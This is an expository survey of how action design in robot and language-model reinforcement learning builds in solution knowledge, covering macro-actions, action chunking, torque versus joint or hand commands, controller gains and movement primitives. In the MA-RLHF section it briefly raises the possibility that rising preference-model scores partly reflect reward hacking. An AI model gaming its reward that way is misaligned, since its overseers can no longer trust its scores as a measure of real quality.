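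Fruit and Lazaric then looked at a case with no restriction cost, to see whether macros help with learning itself. Their learner moves around a square grid, d cells on each side, in search of a target. Each macro goes in one direction for up to m steps and is equally likely to stop after any number of steps from 1 to m. Longer macros mean fewer decisions, but they also make it harder to get to a particular cell. The upper limits on regret with and without macros have a ratio of about

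(1 + 2m²/d) × √(2/(m + 1))

The first factor is the penalty for clumsier movement, and the second is the benefit of making fewer decisions. The best m grows in proportion to the square root of d, the grid's side length. For a 20 by 20 grid, this suggests macros of a few steps. With the best m, the ratio shrinks as the grid grows, roughly halving when the grid is 16 times as wide.

A ratio of upper limits on regret may not match the regret learners actually incur, so Fruit and Lazaric also measured it in an experiment. As the macros got longer, regret first fell and then rose, and the longest macros led to more regret than using none. The best length increased with grid size, as predicted.

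The random stopping is essential. If every macro lasts exactly m steps, the learner may need a long detour or a lucky restart to reach the next cell, like the robot that can't stop on cell 45. Fruit and Lazaric found that no fixed length meets their condition for an improvement.

### Do the solutions repeat themselves?

Ten-step macros suit the corridor because every long journey there consists of the same step repeated. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, turned this intuition into a theorem. It covers tasks without randomness in which the only reward is for reaching a goal. They measured the difficulty of learning from experience as

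number of actions × average number of decisions in the shortest solution

With single steps, reaching a goal 45 cells from the start of the corridor takes 45 decisions with 2 choices each, a product of 90. Adding the two macros reduces this to 9 decisions with 4 choices each, a product of 36. For a goal 3 cells away, the macros raise the product from 6 to 12, because they add choices without reducing the number of decisions.

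Macros therefore help when the same sequences turn up in many solutions, and that is also what makes a set of solutions compressible. A compression program shortens a text by giving brief codes to frequent strings, and a macro gives a brief code to a frequent string of actions. The paper's incompressibility score runs from 0 to 1 in tasks where no sequence of actions solves two different starting positions, such as a Rubik's cube. If a designer adds macros to N₀ primitive actions, for a total of N₊ choices, then

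new difficulty / old difficulty ≥ (N₊ log N₀)/(N₀ log N₊) × incompressibility

With four primitive actions and four macros, the fraction is 4/3. If the solutions are completely incompressible, any four macros will make learning at least a third harder. If the incompressibility is 0.5, four macros could make learning at most a third easier. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gain, which a particular set of macros may not reach.

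Macros and other skills are more likely to help with a separate difficulty, finding the goal for the first time. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* proves that in some tasks a set of skills makes exploration easier but learning from experience harder. But it also describes tasks in which every possible set of macros makes exploration harder, because the solutions look like random strings of actions.

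To test the theory, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama tried 31 sets of macros on each of four tasks, which were two grid worlds, a sliding-tile puzzle and a small Rubik's cube. The best set of macros helped less on tasks whose solutions were less compressible. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the effect, but its direction was the same for every learning algorithm they tried. So before writing any macros, a designer could collect some solutions and check whether the same sequences recur. This requires already having solutions, or at least a good idea of what they look like.

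### Repeated actions in Atari games

The most widely used macro-action is repeating one action for several frames, which is so simple that people rarely think of it as a macro-action. Atari games run at 60 frames per second. The system in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih and colleagues, 2015), which learned to play dozens of these games from the screen, chose an action only on every fourth frame and repeated it in between. It therefore made 15 decisions per second and could play about four times as many games with the same computation.

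This assumes that nothing in the game requires a faster reaction. The number of repeated frames is a small piece of solution knowledge, but it also had to suit the particular game. In Space Invaders, an earlier version of the system, from 2013, couldn't see the blinking lasers when it looked at every fourth frame, so the researchers had it look at every third. In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (2015), Braylan and colleagues found that the number of repeated frames strongly affected success in all six games they tested, and that large numbers gave the best results then known in two of them.

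### Chunks of robot actions

In recent robotics research, the designer often chooses the length of a macro-action and leaves its contents to the learner. These macro-actions, called action chunks, are short sequences of commands (such as torques, joint angles or hand positions) that a policy produces all at once and the robot carries out without checking its sensors again. The learner can fill a chunk with any commands, so it loses only the ability to react before the chunk ends.

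Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, applied this to robots that first learn from recordings and then practise. Their method, Q-chunking, estimates the value of a whole chunk of h actions:

Q(s, a₁…aₕ) ← r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰQ(s′, next chunk)

When a learner assigns values to chunks of h actions, each update carries reward information back h steps instead of one. A learner could match this speed by crediting the sum of h recorded rewards to the first action alone. But the later actions in the recording may be mistakes that the learner would no longer make, and they would wrongly lower the first action's estimated value. A chunk's value refers to all h actions, so this particular error doesn't arise.

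On 25 simulated manipulation tasks, one version of the method succeeded 86% of the time with chunks of five actions and 63% without chunks. Adding up several recorded rewards without chunks gave 50%, so faster updates alone can't explain the gain. The robot's hand also paused less and covered more ground early in training, as expected if chunks improve exploration.

The chunks weren't the only cause, because Q-chunking also keeps the learner close to the sequences in the recordings, which are full of purposeful movements. When the researchers gave chunks to a different algorithm that lacked this constraint, its success rate fell from 67% to 61%. On a set of tasks with three cubes, chunks of 10 worked best. With chunks of 25, the learner improved faster at first but finished with a lower success rate, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. The researchers suspected that the longest chunks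 made the robot too slow to react or were too hard for the network to produce.

### Lucky chunks

Chunked value estimates are unbiased only if the recorded actions didn't depend on what happened partway through the chunk, though researchers often describe them as unbiased, as *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Suppose a person steers a robot towards two doors, one of which opens at random when the robot approaches, and then steers it through the open one. Every recording of "forward, then left" ends in success, because the person only went left when the left door was open. The learner therefore values the chunk as if it always works, when it would work only half the time if the robot carried it out without checking which door was open.

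Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, proved that such errors can make a learner prefer a very poor chunk even when the data contains a good one. They also calculated how much return a robot can lose by acting in chunks. The loss depends on ε, which measures how far the outcomes drift from the recorded ones if the robot replays an expert's actions without looking. In a fully predictable world, ε is zero and acting in chunks loses no return. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and chunks of five actions, the loss can reach 17% of the highest possible return in the worst case, because small deviations recur in chunk after chunk.

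Their remedy is to use long chunks for estimating values and short ones for acting, so that reward information still spreads quickly through the value estimates but the robot responds to new observations more often. In *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, Song, Park and Lee (2026) go further by having the robot choose one action at a time and using the chunked values only to guide its single-action estimates during training. The final policy can react at every step, so it avoids the loss from committing to chunks, although errors in the chunked values can still distort what it learns.

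In *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Gireesh, Ju and Wang (2026) let the robot choose the length of each chunk. A robot arm can safely commit to a long movement through empty space, but it needs frequent feedback when it touches an object. Picking the length with the highest estimated value failed because estimates for longer chunks are discounted more heavily, so the robot always chose a length of one. Gireesh and colleagues instead compared each chunk with what the recorded behaviour would typically achieve over the same number of steps. This raised success on the 25 tasks from 86% to 96%. Part of the gain came from training value estimates for several lengths, which helped even when the robot didn't adapt the chunk length.

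In the same comparison, the method from *Decoupled Q-Chunking* scored only 52%, although it had outperformed the alternatives in the paper's own tests. In those tests, a robot learned from recordings alone to reach whatever goal it was given, whereas these tasks had fixed rewards and allowed practice. The best way to use chunks evidently depends on the training set-up as well as the task.

### Macro-actions over words

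A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model that has learned people's preferences scores the finished answer, and training has to divide the credit for that score among several hundred tokens. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups neighbouring tokens into macro-actions to make this easier. It compares groups of fixed length, groups of random length, groups that follow the grammar of the sentence, and groups that end where the text becomes harder to predict. Fixed-length groups worked best, even though they contain the least knowledge of language.

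With these macros, the model still chooses each token separately and can write anything it could write before. Only the training calculation changes, since it scores each group of tokens as a unit and adjusts the probability of all its tokens together. A badly chosen group can make credit assignment less precise.

Chai and colleagues found that their method matched the scores of standard training 1.7 to 2 times faster and then exceeded them, by up to 30% in summarising text. The summarisation scores come from the preference model, which is a proxy, so a faster rise could partly reflect faster reward hacking. Human judges and GPT-4 also preferred the new method's answers, which makes reward hacking less likely to be the main explanation, although each of these comparisons used only 50 examples. The improvement also reached 30% in programming tasks, where tests can check whether the code works.

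## Should a robot learner command torques, joint angles or hand positions?

A macro-action determines how long a decision lasts. The designer of a robot also has to choose what each decision commands. The motors of a robot arm produce torque, the twisting force at a joint, so every command must eventually become a torque. A policy that commands torques directly has to learn everything about moving the arm. If it commands joint angles or hand positions, a hand-written controller converts them into torques, using a formula that contains knowledge the policy doesn't have to learn.

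### The layers between a policy and the motors

Take a single joint at angle q, turning at speed v. The usual way to command an angle is through a proportional-derivative (PD) controller:

torque = K(q* − q) − Dv

Here q* is the target angle, K is the stiffness and D is the damping; K and D are called the gains. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a brake. With K = 50 and D = 2, a joint at rest 0.2 radians short of its target receives a torque of 10 newton-metres. If it is at the same angle but turning towards the target at 1 radian per second, it receives 8 newton-metres.

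The controller runs much faster than the policy. In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the policy chose a command 20 times a second, while the controller recalculated the torques 500 times a second. If the arm bumps into something, the controller can therefore respond up to 25 times before the policy chooses again.

The table gives the common types of command in simplified form. A star marks a target, x is the position of the hand and u is its velocity.

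| Command | How the layer computes torque | Knowledge in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | torque = command | None, or only how to cancel gravity |
| Joint velocity | D(v* − v) | How strongly to correct an error in speed |
| Joint position | K(q* − q) − Dv | How strongly to correct an error in angle, and how much to brake |
| Hand position, by inverse kinematics | Find joint angles q* that put the hand at x*, then use the joint position law | The lengths and arrangement of the arm's links |
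| Hand position, by impedance control | Jᵀ[K(x* − x) − Du] | The arm's geometry, and how springy the hand should be in each direction |
| Hand position and stiffness | The same, but the policy also chooses K and D | The arm's geometry and the idea of a spring, but not its stiffness |

The Jacobian J is a matrix that gives the hand's movement for a small turn of each joint. Its transpose Jᵀ converts a force at the hand into joint torques. For a single link half a metre long, a sideways force of 10 newtons at the tip corresponds to 5 newton-metres at the joint. Any of these layers can also include a model of the arm's mass so that the controller compensates for gravity and momentum.

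Hand commands have the advantage of meaning the same thing everywhere in the workspace. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) gives the example of pushing upwards on a held object, which is the same action wherever the hand is, whereas the joint torques that achieve it depend on how the arm is bent. The disadvantage is that near certain poses, called singularities, inverse kinematics can turn a small hand movement into a large change in the joint angles, as *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. For example, if an arm with two half-metre links is stretched out straight, its elbow has to bend by 16 degrees to bring the hand 1 centimetre closer to the shoulder. With the elbow bent at a right angle, the same movement takes less than 2 degrees.

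### Early comparisons in simulation

*Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2017) compared torques, muscle activations, target joint angles and target joint speeds. The simulated walkers moved in two dimensions and had to imitate a given gait. Commands with feedback built in, such as target angles, led to faster learning and sturdier walking than direct torques. Changing the structure of the neural network made no noticeable difference to these results.

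Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma (2019), in *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks*, used a simulated arm with seven joints. The tasks were to push a peg into a hole with 2 millimetres of clearance, hammer in a nail, and slide a block without knocking it over. They trained a learner on each type of command with two learning algorithms. The learner that used impedance control of the hand reached the required standard first in all six combinations of task and algorithm. In hammering, it needed 110,000 steps with one algorithm and 12,000 with the other, compared with 450,000 and 145,000 for the learner that commanded torques. In the sliding task, the torque learner failed to reach the standard within 5 million steps with one of the algorithms.

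Much of this is because the reward depended mainly on where the peg, nail or block was, which is more simply related to the hand's position than to the joint angles. A joint-level learner also has to learn which combinations of joint angles put the hand in the right place. By choosing hand commands, the designer builds in the assumption that the hand's position matters, which was correct in these tasks.

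The comparison favoured torques in one way, because Varin and colleagues switched off gravity for the peg and the nail. With gravity on and nothing to cancel it, the torque learner mastered none of the tasks. But the comparison also favoured the more elaborate controllers, which used the simulator's own equations of motion. A real robot's controller has only an approximate model, and the study left open how much that would matter.

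The next question was how stiff the hand should be. Martín-Martín and colleagues let a policy choose the stiffness as well as the hand's movement, and tested this variable impedance on three simulated tasks:

- **Following a path through four points in the air.** Most types of command succeeded. The exceptions were joint torques and hand positions with a low fixed stiffness.
- **Opening a door to 60 degrees.** A medium fixed stiffness worked as well as variable stiffness in the end and learned faster, because the designers had already chosen a suitable value. With low stiffness, the arm couldn't overcome the door's friction.
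- **Wiping a table of unknown height.** Variable stiffness learned fastest and wiped the most. It pressed with an average of 28 newtons, safely below the arm's limit of 40, while the other learners pressed harder or too lightly to wipe.

Variable stiffness therefore helped when the task required continuous control of force, but was unnecessary when one setting suited the whole task. When the researchers added a penalty for using energy in path following, the only hand-level learners that consistently saved energy without getting worse at the task were those with variable stiffness.

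A designer can also have the controller adjust the stiffness. *Learning Robotic Manipulation Skills Using an Adaptive Force-Impedance Action Space* (Ulmer, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that raises the stiffness in proportion to the tracking error and otherwise lowers it at a steady rate. The policy then has fewer numbers to choose, and it learned faster than the alternatives on three simulated tasks. But the designer has to set the rates at which the stiffness rises and falls, which brings back some of the tuning that variable impedance was meant to avoid.

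### The ranking changed on real arms

Most robot learners practise in simulation because random exploration can break a real arm. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) trained 250 agents with 13 types of command to reach a point or push a box, then ran the best policies on a real arm. The table shows percentage success rates for five of these command types.

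| Command | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 100 | 64 | 40 | Too dangerous to try |
| Joint position | 100 | 6 | 87 | 4 |
| Joint velocity | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Hand position | 99 | 25 | 100 | 57 |
| Hand velocity | 100 | 43 | 99 | 73 |

The simulation results gave almost no sign of these differences. Policies that commanded hand velocity learned best overall in simulation, but they succeeded in fewer than half of the real reaching trials.

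Joint position control did worst because the target angle could jump from one step to the next. The policy chose a new angle from the joint's full range 60 times a second, and a simulated arm tries to follow any target it receives. The real arm has limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The joint position policies broke at least one of these limits at every step, so the arm's safety filter kept altering their commands. When the researchers added the same kind of limiter to the simulation, learning became much worse.

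A velocity command avoids much of this problem because even a sudden change of speed moves the joint gradually. Commanding joint positions as small changes from the current angle has a similar effect, and on the real arm it raised their success rate from 6% to 86% in reaching and from 4% to 48% in pushing.

The study also suggests that building in more knowledge does not always help. Hand commands build in everything that joint commands do, plus the geometry of the arm. But they also add a feedback loop, which behaved differently on the real arm than in simulation, and the policy had learned to rely on its simulated behavior.

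### Absolute targets or changes?

Imitation learning raises the same choice without the gap between simulation and reality, because a person can steer the real robot to record examples. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far, with more than 500 trained models and 13,000 attempts on real robots. The researchers varied whether the policy commanded the joints or the hand, and whether it gave absolute targets ("put the hand at this point") or changes ("move the hand 3 centimetres left").

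They also used two kinds of network. A regression policy outputs a single answer and learns by reducing its squared error. A flow-matching policy turns random noise into an action, as a diffusion policy does, so it can represent several ways to do the same task. The table gives average scores out of 100 for one arm on three tasks: touching a cube, picking up a cup, and putting a cup on a plate. Incomplete attempts could earn partial credit, such as half marks for touching the cup without lifting it.

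| Network | Hand, absolute | Hand, change | Joints, absolute | Joints, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 69.0 | 89.6 | 77.3 | 88.0 |
| Flow matching | 74.0 | 91.4 | 85.0 | 95.9 |

Commanding changes rather than absolute targets raised the score in every column pair, by 11 to 21 points. Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to absolute targets being harder to learn. To output one, the network has to work out from camera images where everything is in the robot's coordinates, whereas to output a change it only needs to detect that the cup is slightly to the left of the gripper.

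They describe the advantage as consistent, but their detailed results contain an exception. They tested both networks with 100, 250 and 500 recorded examples on a task where one arm had to drop a cube into a bowl held by the other. With hand commands, absolute targets scored higher in four of these six comparisons, though the differences were mostly small. Coordinating two arms may depend more on knowing where each hand is in space.

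### Why small errors add up

"Change" has two possible meanings when a policy plans a whole chunk of actions at once. Suppose the hand is at position s when the chunk begins, and the network outputs the numbers z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. With step-wise changes, each number is a movement from the previous target:

target k = s + z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ

With chunk-wise changes, each number is a movement from the starting position:

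target k = s + zₖ

In the step-wise version, an error in any zᵢ also shifts every later target. If each number is 1 millimetre too large, the thirtieth target is 30 millimetres off. Independent random errors of about 1 millimetre partly cancel, but the thirtieth target is still typically off by 5 or 6 millimetres. In the chunk-wise version, the thirtieth target contains only the error in z₃₀, so it is off by about 1 millimetre in both cases.

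Feng and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the worst case. If a chunk has k steps, and the size of an error is the square root of the sum of squares over the chunk, then step-wise changes can multiply the prediction error by about

(2k + 1)/π

This is roughly 19 for 30 steps and 39 for 60. For chunk-wise changes and for absolute targets, the factor is 1.

The theorem compares prediction errors of equal size, which may be unfair to step-wise changes because a single step is a much smaller movement than the displacement over a whole chunk, and a network might predict it more precisely. If every prediction were too large by 1% of the movement it described, both versions would end up equally far off. The experiments are therefore the better evidence. Chunk-wise changes scored higher on all three single-arm tasks, by 10 points or more on average, and also did better when the researchers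 repeated the test with flow matching.

A weakness of chunk-wise changes is that all the targets are relative to the arm's position at the start of the chunk, which goes out of date. The networks predicted 60 steps, or two seconds, ahead. Policies that commanded changes did best when they carried out only about half of those steps before taking a new observation, whereas absolute targets worked better with longer stretches. The best type of command therefore depends partly on the length of the macro-action.

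### Joints or hand?

In the imitation experiments, joint commands were usually better than hand commands when the network was powerful, the examples were plentiful and the robot stayed the same. With regression and 100 examples per task, changes in hand position scored 76 and changes in joint angle scored 70. With 500 examples, joint commands led by 91 to 90. A joint-level network has to learn the arm's geometry, which takes data, but afterwards it doesn't depend on inverse kinematics.

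Hand commands did better when transferring knowledge from one robot to another, or from π₀, a large model already trained on many robots, to a new task. The instruction "move the hand left" has the same effect on two arms with different links, whereas "turn the second joint by 5 degrees" can move their hands differently. Martín-Martín and colleagues had seen the same advantage in simulation when they moved policies from one make of arm to another without retraining. In path following, only the policies with hand commands still worked.

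In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies for a robot with a camera on its wrist. The policies learned in simulation to pick up or push a small block, then ran on a real arm. With each of the four types of command, they picked up the block at least 98% of the time in simulation, but the results on the real arm were very different.

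| Command | Picked up the block (%) | Median time per attempt (s) | Median distance pushed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 100 | 3.6 | 0.405 |
| Change in joint position | 100 | 2.1 | 0.104 |
| Change in hand position | 42 | 14.8 | 0.050 |
| Hand velocity | 0 | 9.0 | 0.000 |

Commanding joint velocities also gave the smoothest movements, although the robot hit the block's edges hard in the pushing task. Commanding changes in joint position let the robot pick up the block faster but required careful tuning of the stiffness. Both improved on a hand-written script that always succeeded but took 16 seconds.

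Azimi and colleagues suspect inverse kinematics, the calculation that converts hand commands into joint angles. If the simulated arm's links differ slightly from the real ones, the calculated angles will be slightly wrong, and near a singularity the calculation can produce commands that real motors can't follow. The numbers for hand commands are less certain than they look because each comes from 12 picking attempts and 10 pushing attempts by one selected policy per task. They also cover only one way of carrying out hand commands. The 2019 studies instead used impedance control, which converts the error in the hand's position into torques without first solving for target joint angles.

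These results conflict less with the imitation study than they seem. Feng's policies learned from recordings of the real arm, so any quirks in its inverse kinematics were already in the data, whereas Azimi's policies were exposed to those quirks only after training. The evidence from 2023 and 2026 favours joint velocity for a learner that practises in simulation. For one that imitates recordings, it favours chunk-wise changes, with joint commands for a single well-documented robot and hand commands for skills that must transfer between robots.

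A designer may not have to choose between joint angles and hand positions. In *Implicit Kinematic Policies*, Ganapathi, Florence and colleagues (2022) trained a network to score possible actions, giving it each action both as joint angles and as the resulting hand position. On three simulated tasks, it matched or beat networks that used the better of the two forms for that task. The designer still has to supply the arm's geometry, but does not have to guess which form will make the task easier.

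### When a position target is really a torque

All these comparisons treat a position command as a request to go somewhere. But a learner has no reason to use it that way. It observes the joint's angle and speed, and through experience it can find out what torque each target produces. Rearranging the PD formula gives the target that produces any desired torque:

q* = q + (torque + Dv)/K

Suppose the joint is at 0.3 radians and turning at 1 radian per second, with K = 50 and D = 2 as before. To get 10 newton-metres, the policy commands an angle of 0.54 radians. The joint may never reach that angle, because the policy can choose a new target a moment later. In that case, the commanded angle serves only to set the torque.

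Research on legged robots gives direct evidence that position targets can serve this purpose. *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) trained a network to imitate an expert controller that commanded torques. The network output joint positions, so the researchers used the formula above to convert the expert's torques into position targets. *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) describes a policy that shifts the target relative to the measured angle. This limits the torque and makes the leg softer than its fixed gains alone would make it, so the robot can cushion an impact.

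A position target acts more like a torque command when the stiffness is low, because the controller then changes the torque less as the joint moves between the policy's decisions. If the policy acts 50 times a second, the joint in the example turns another 0.02 radians before the next decision. With K = 50, the torque falls from 10 to 9 newton-metres in that time, so it stays close to its initial value. With K = 500, it falls from 10 to zero. This fits the observation in *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2022) that policies with low stiffness behave like torque controllers, track their targets poorly and are more robust. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes low-stiffness control as similar to torque control, and lets the policy choose the stiffness too.

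The formula also only approximates a real motor. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that an idealised motor model failed to predict the torques of a real robot's joints. A small neural network given the recent history of position errors and speeds predicted the torques almost perfectly. The learner can still use targets to produce torques, but the relationship between them has to be learned or measured.

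In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) tested whether the gains still determine how a robot behaves once a learned policy controls the targets. A policy with a soft controller learned to resist pushes stiffly when they pushed the arm at random during training and rewarded it for holding its pose. A policy with a stiff controller learned to yield when they relaxed the reward for holding the pose and penalised abrupt changes in its commands. In both cases the reward, rather than the gains, determined the robot's behaviour.

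Soft gains therefore do not by themselves ensure that a robot will be gentle with fragile objects, which is a common reason for choosing them. If the policy can command distant targets, the robot can still behave roughly, and it will learn to do so if that earns more reward. The controller then affects which behaviours are easy to find without ruling out the others. In seven simulated tasks, Bronars and colleagues found successful policies at all four extremes of stiffness and damping, provided that they tuned the other training settings to match.

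The gains do restrict the learner if the designer also limits how far away a target can be. A hand with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and a maximum offset of 5 centimetres can push with no more than 5 newtons when it is still. This may be why the softest controller failed to open the door in the 2019 experiments, in which case more training would not have helped.

Even when the gains rule nothing out, they can affect whether learning succeeds. In imitation learning, Bronars and colleagues found that soft, heavily damped controllers worked best on all six tasks they tested. They kept the recorded movements almost identical and changed only the targets that encoded them. The networks predicted the soft controllers' targets less accurately but succeeded more often. An error of 0.01 radians in the target changes the torque by 0.5 newton-metres when K = 50 and by 5 newton-metres when K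 = 500, so a soft controller tolerates larger errors. Several large collections of robot recordings nevertheless appear to come from stiff controllers, judging by how closely the arms follow their commands.

Policies transferred worst from simulation to a real arm when the controller was both stiff and heavily damped, even though such controllers were the easiest to model accurately. The arm tended to shake, because the controller responded strongly to small differences between the simulated and real robots and the policy then reacted to that response. Having the policy act 10 times a second instead of 100 cut the share of runs with shaking from 22% to 5%, but it also slowed the policy's reactions.

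A firm limit on force must therefore act on the force or torque itself, after the controller has calculated it, rather than depend on the stiffness or the policy. Martín-Martín and colleagues used such a safeguard when they tested their wiping policy on a real whiteboard, stopping the arm if the force exceeded what it could safely bear. The policy succeeded in eight of ten trials, and in one of the two failures the arm moved abruptly and triggered the safety stop.

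## What do movement primitives and structured policies build in?

A robot that commands joint angles or hand positions still has to choose a new target many times a second. But many useful movements have a predictable form. A reach ends at rest, for example, and walking repeats a cycle. A designer can build this form into the formula or network that produces the commands, so the learner only has to find the parameters.

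### A spring, a push and a clock

The best-known formula of this kind is the dynamic movement primitive. Ijspeert, Nakanishi and Schaal (2002), in *Learning Attractor Landscapes for Learning Motor Primitives*, suggested that a robot could learn a complex movement by transforming a simple one instead of starting from scratch. Their simple movement is that of a damped spring pulled towards a goal. Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamical Movement Primitives*, give the equations for one joint:

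τ dy/dt = z

τ dz/dt = α[β(g − y) − z] + f

Here y is the planned position, g is the goal, and z is the planned velocity multiplied by τ, which sets how long the movement lasts. The constants α and β set the spring's strength and damping. With β = α/4 and no push f, a joint that starts at rest approaches the goal without overshooting. The formula resembles a PD controller, but the spring is simulated and produces a planned movement, which a real controller then has to follow.

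The push f, called the forcing term, gives the movement its shape. It depends on a clock variable x that starts at 1 and fades towards 0:

τ dx/dt = −cx

f = x(g − y₀) × [w₁ψ₁(x) + … + wₙψₙ(x)] / [ψ₁(x) + … + ψₙ(x)]

Each ψ is a bump that peaks at a different moment of the movement, y₀ is the starting position, and the robot learns the weights w. A positive weight pushes the joint in the direction of the goal during its part of the movement, and a negative weight pushes it the other way. Each joint has its own spring and weights, but all joints share one clock, which keeps them coordinated. If a person demonstrates the movement, the robot can calculate the push that would have produced it and fit the weights by regression, without trial and error.

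### What is guaranteed, and what becomes hard

The planned movement always settles at the goal. To see why, move f inside the bracket. The spring then behaves as if it were aiming at the point

g + f/(αβ)

The fraction in the formula for f is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest weight, and the clock shrinks the whole term towards zero. Suppose α = 25, β = 6.25 and c = 4.6, the reach is 40 centimetres long, and the largest weight is 500. After τ seconds, x has fallen to 0.01 and the spring pulls towards a point at most 1.3 centimetres from the goal. After twice that time, the point is at most about a tenth of a millimetre from the goal. The movement therefore approaches the goal whatever weights the learner tries, although large weights can make it arrive late.

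The plan is also smooth, because the push changes the acceleration and the position changes only gradually. Suddenly changing the goal halfway makes the acceleration jump, which Ijspeert and colleagues avoid by moving the goal gradually.

The factor (g − y₀) also builds in the assumption that a longer movement should be an enlarged copy of a shorter one. Ijspeert and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten letter "a". When they moved the end point far away, the primitive drew a larger "a" with the factor and something closer to a "u" without it. But the factor is zero when a movement ends where it began, so the basic formula can't produce a wave of the hand. One remedy is to scale the push by the size of the demonstrated movement instead.

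None of this guarantees success at the task, because the guarantee covers only the planned movement, and an obstacle can still stop the arm. If the learner also chooses the goal, it may choose the wrong one, and the primitive will still guide the hand there.

Sudden changes of plan and reactions to contact are harder to express, because the push depends on the clock and not on what is happening. Suppose a robot is reaching around a vase and somebody holds its arm for half a second. The clock keeps running, so the sideways push may be over by the time the person lets go, in which case the spring pulls the hand straight towards the goal and into the vase. Engineers can add terms that slow the clock when the arm falls behind, or that change the movement in response to a measured force. *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Saveriano, Abu-Dakka and colleagues, 2021) reviews many such extensions.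 Each requires the designer to decide in advance which signals matter and how the movement should respond.

### Seventy numbers instead of a thousand

A movement primitive with ten weights for each of an arm's seven joints has 70 numbers to learn, or 77 if the learner also sets each joint's goal. A list of commands for a three-second movement, at 50 commands per second, would contain 3 × 50 × 7 = 1,050 numbers. A neural network that chooses each command from the current state usually has thousands of weights, but it can respond to what it observes during the movement.

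Having fewer numbers also changes how the robot experiments. Independent random shifts at every step mostly cancel, like the random steps in the corridor. Changing a primitive's weights alters a whole stretch of the movement, so the robot tries visibly different movements without shaking.

Probabilistic movement primitives make the range of possible movements explicit. They drop the spring and describe the position directly as a sum of bumps:

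y(t) = w₁φ₁(t) + … + wₙφₙ(t)

The weights are random, with a mean and a covariance matrix Σ that a designer can estimate from several demonstrations. If φ(t) is the list of bump heights at time t, the variance of the position at that time is φ(t)ᵀΣφ(t). If people pouring tea start from different places but all pass close to the same point above the cup, the variance will be large at first and small over the cup. The robot can infer from this where precision matters. The robot can also calculate which weights remain likely if the hand has to pass through a new point.

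Without the spring, the movement is no longer guaranteed to reach its goal. A later version, the probabilistic dynamic movement primitive, solves the spring equation in advance. *TOP-ERL* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives its formula, which adds two terms to the weighted sum so that a new movement begins at exactly the robot's current position and speed.

### Ball in a cup

The classic test of learning with these primitives is a children's toy with a ball hanging from a cup on a string. The player has to jerk the cup so that the ball flies up, and then catch it. In *Policy Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics*, Kober and Peters (2008) taught a real arm with seven joints to do this. A person first guided the arm through the movement once, for about three seconds. They fitted 31 weights per joint to this demonstration, 217 in all. The arm then reproduced the movement quite accurately,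 but the ball missed the cup by several centimetres.

The robot then practised. It received a single reward per attempt, at the moment when the ball fell past the level of the cup's rim:

reward = exp(−100d²)

where d is the horizontal distance between the ball and the centre of the cup. With distances in metres, a perfect catch earns 1, a miss by 10 centimetres earns 0.37, and a miss by 20 centimetres earns 0.02. If the ball never rises above the rim, the reward is zero.

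After each group of attempts, the learning algorithm, called PoWER, moves the weights towards the changes that worked best. In simplified form,

new weight = old weight + (sum of reward × change) / (sum of rewards)

If three attempts changed a weight by +2, −1 and +1 and earned rewards of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the weight goes up by 1.6. The robot first caught the ball after 42 to 45 attempts, succeeded regularly after about 75, and caught it every time after 100. Kober and Peters report that methods that added independent noise at every step were too fragile for this task on the real arm.

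The designers didn't have to reward the robot for swinging or for lifting the ball, but they still built knowledge of the solution into the demonstration and the reward. The demonstration had to bring the ball above the rim, since otherwise every attempt would have scored zero and the robot would have had nothing to compare. The robot needed at least 31 weights per joint to copy the demonstration well enough to do this. The reward counted only a falling ball, because the robot could otherwise have learned to hit the bottom of the cup with the ball from below, which brings the ball very close to the right place.

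### One score for a whole movement

A learner that chooses one set of weights and receives one total reward makes only one decision, so it doesn't have to work out which of many actions earned a late reward. It can learn from a reward at the end as easily as from the sum of many small ones, so the designer has less need to add rewards for progress. The total can also depend on the whole history of the attempt, for example on the highest point reached in a jump. Researchers call such a reward non-Markovian because the current state and action alone don't determine it.

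Otto, Celik and colleagues (2022) combined this approach with neural networks in *Deep Black-Box Reinforcement Learning with Movement Primitives*. Their network takes a description of the task, such as where a box has to go, and outputs the weights of a probabilistic primitive. In simulated box pushing, the standard step-by-step algorithm PPO succeeded when the reward measured the box's distance from its goal at every step, but failed when the reward came only at the end. The whole-movement learner succeeded with both rewards. It succeeded only partly when the final reward also required the box to be near the goal.

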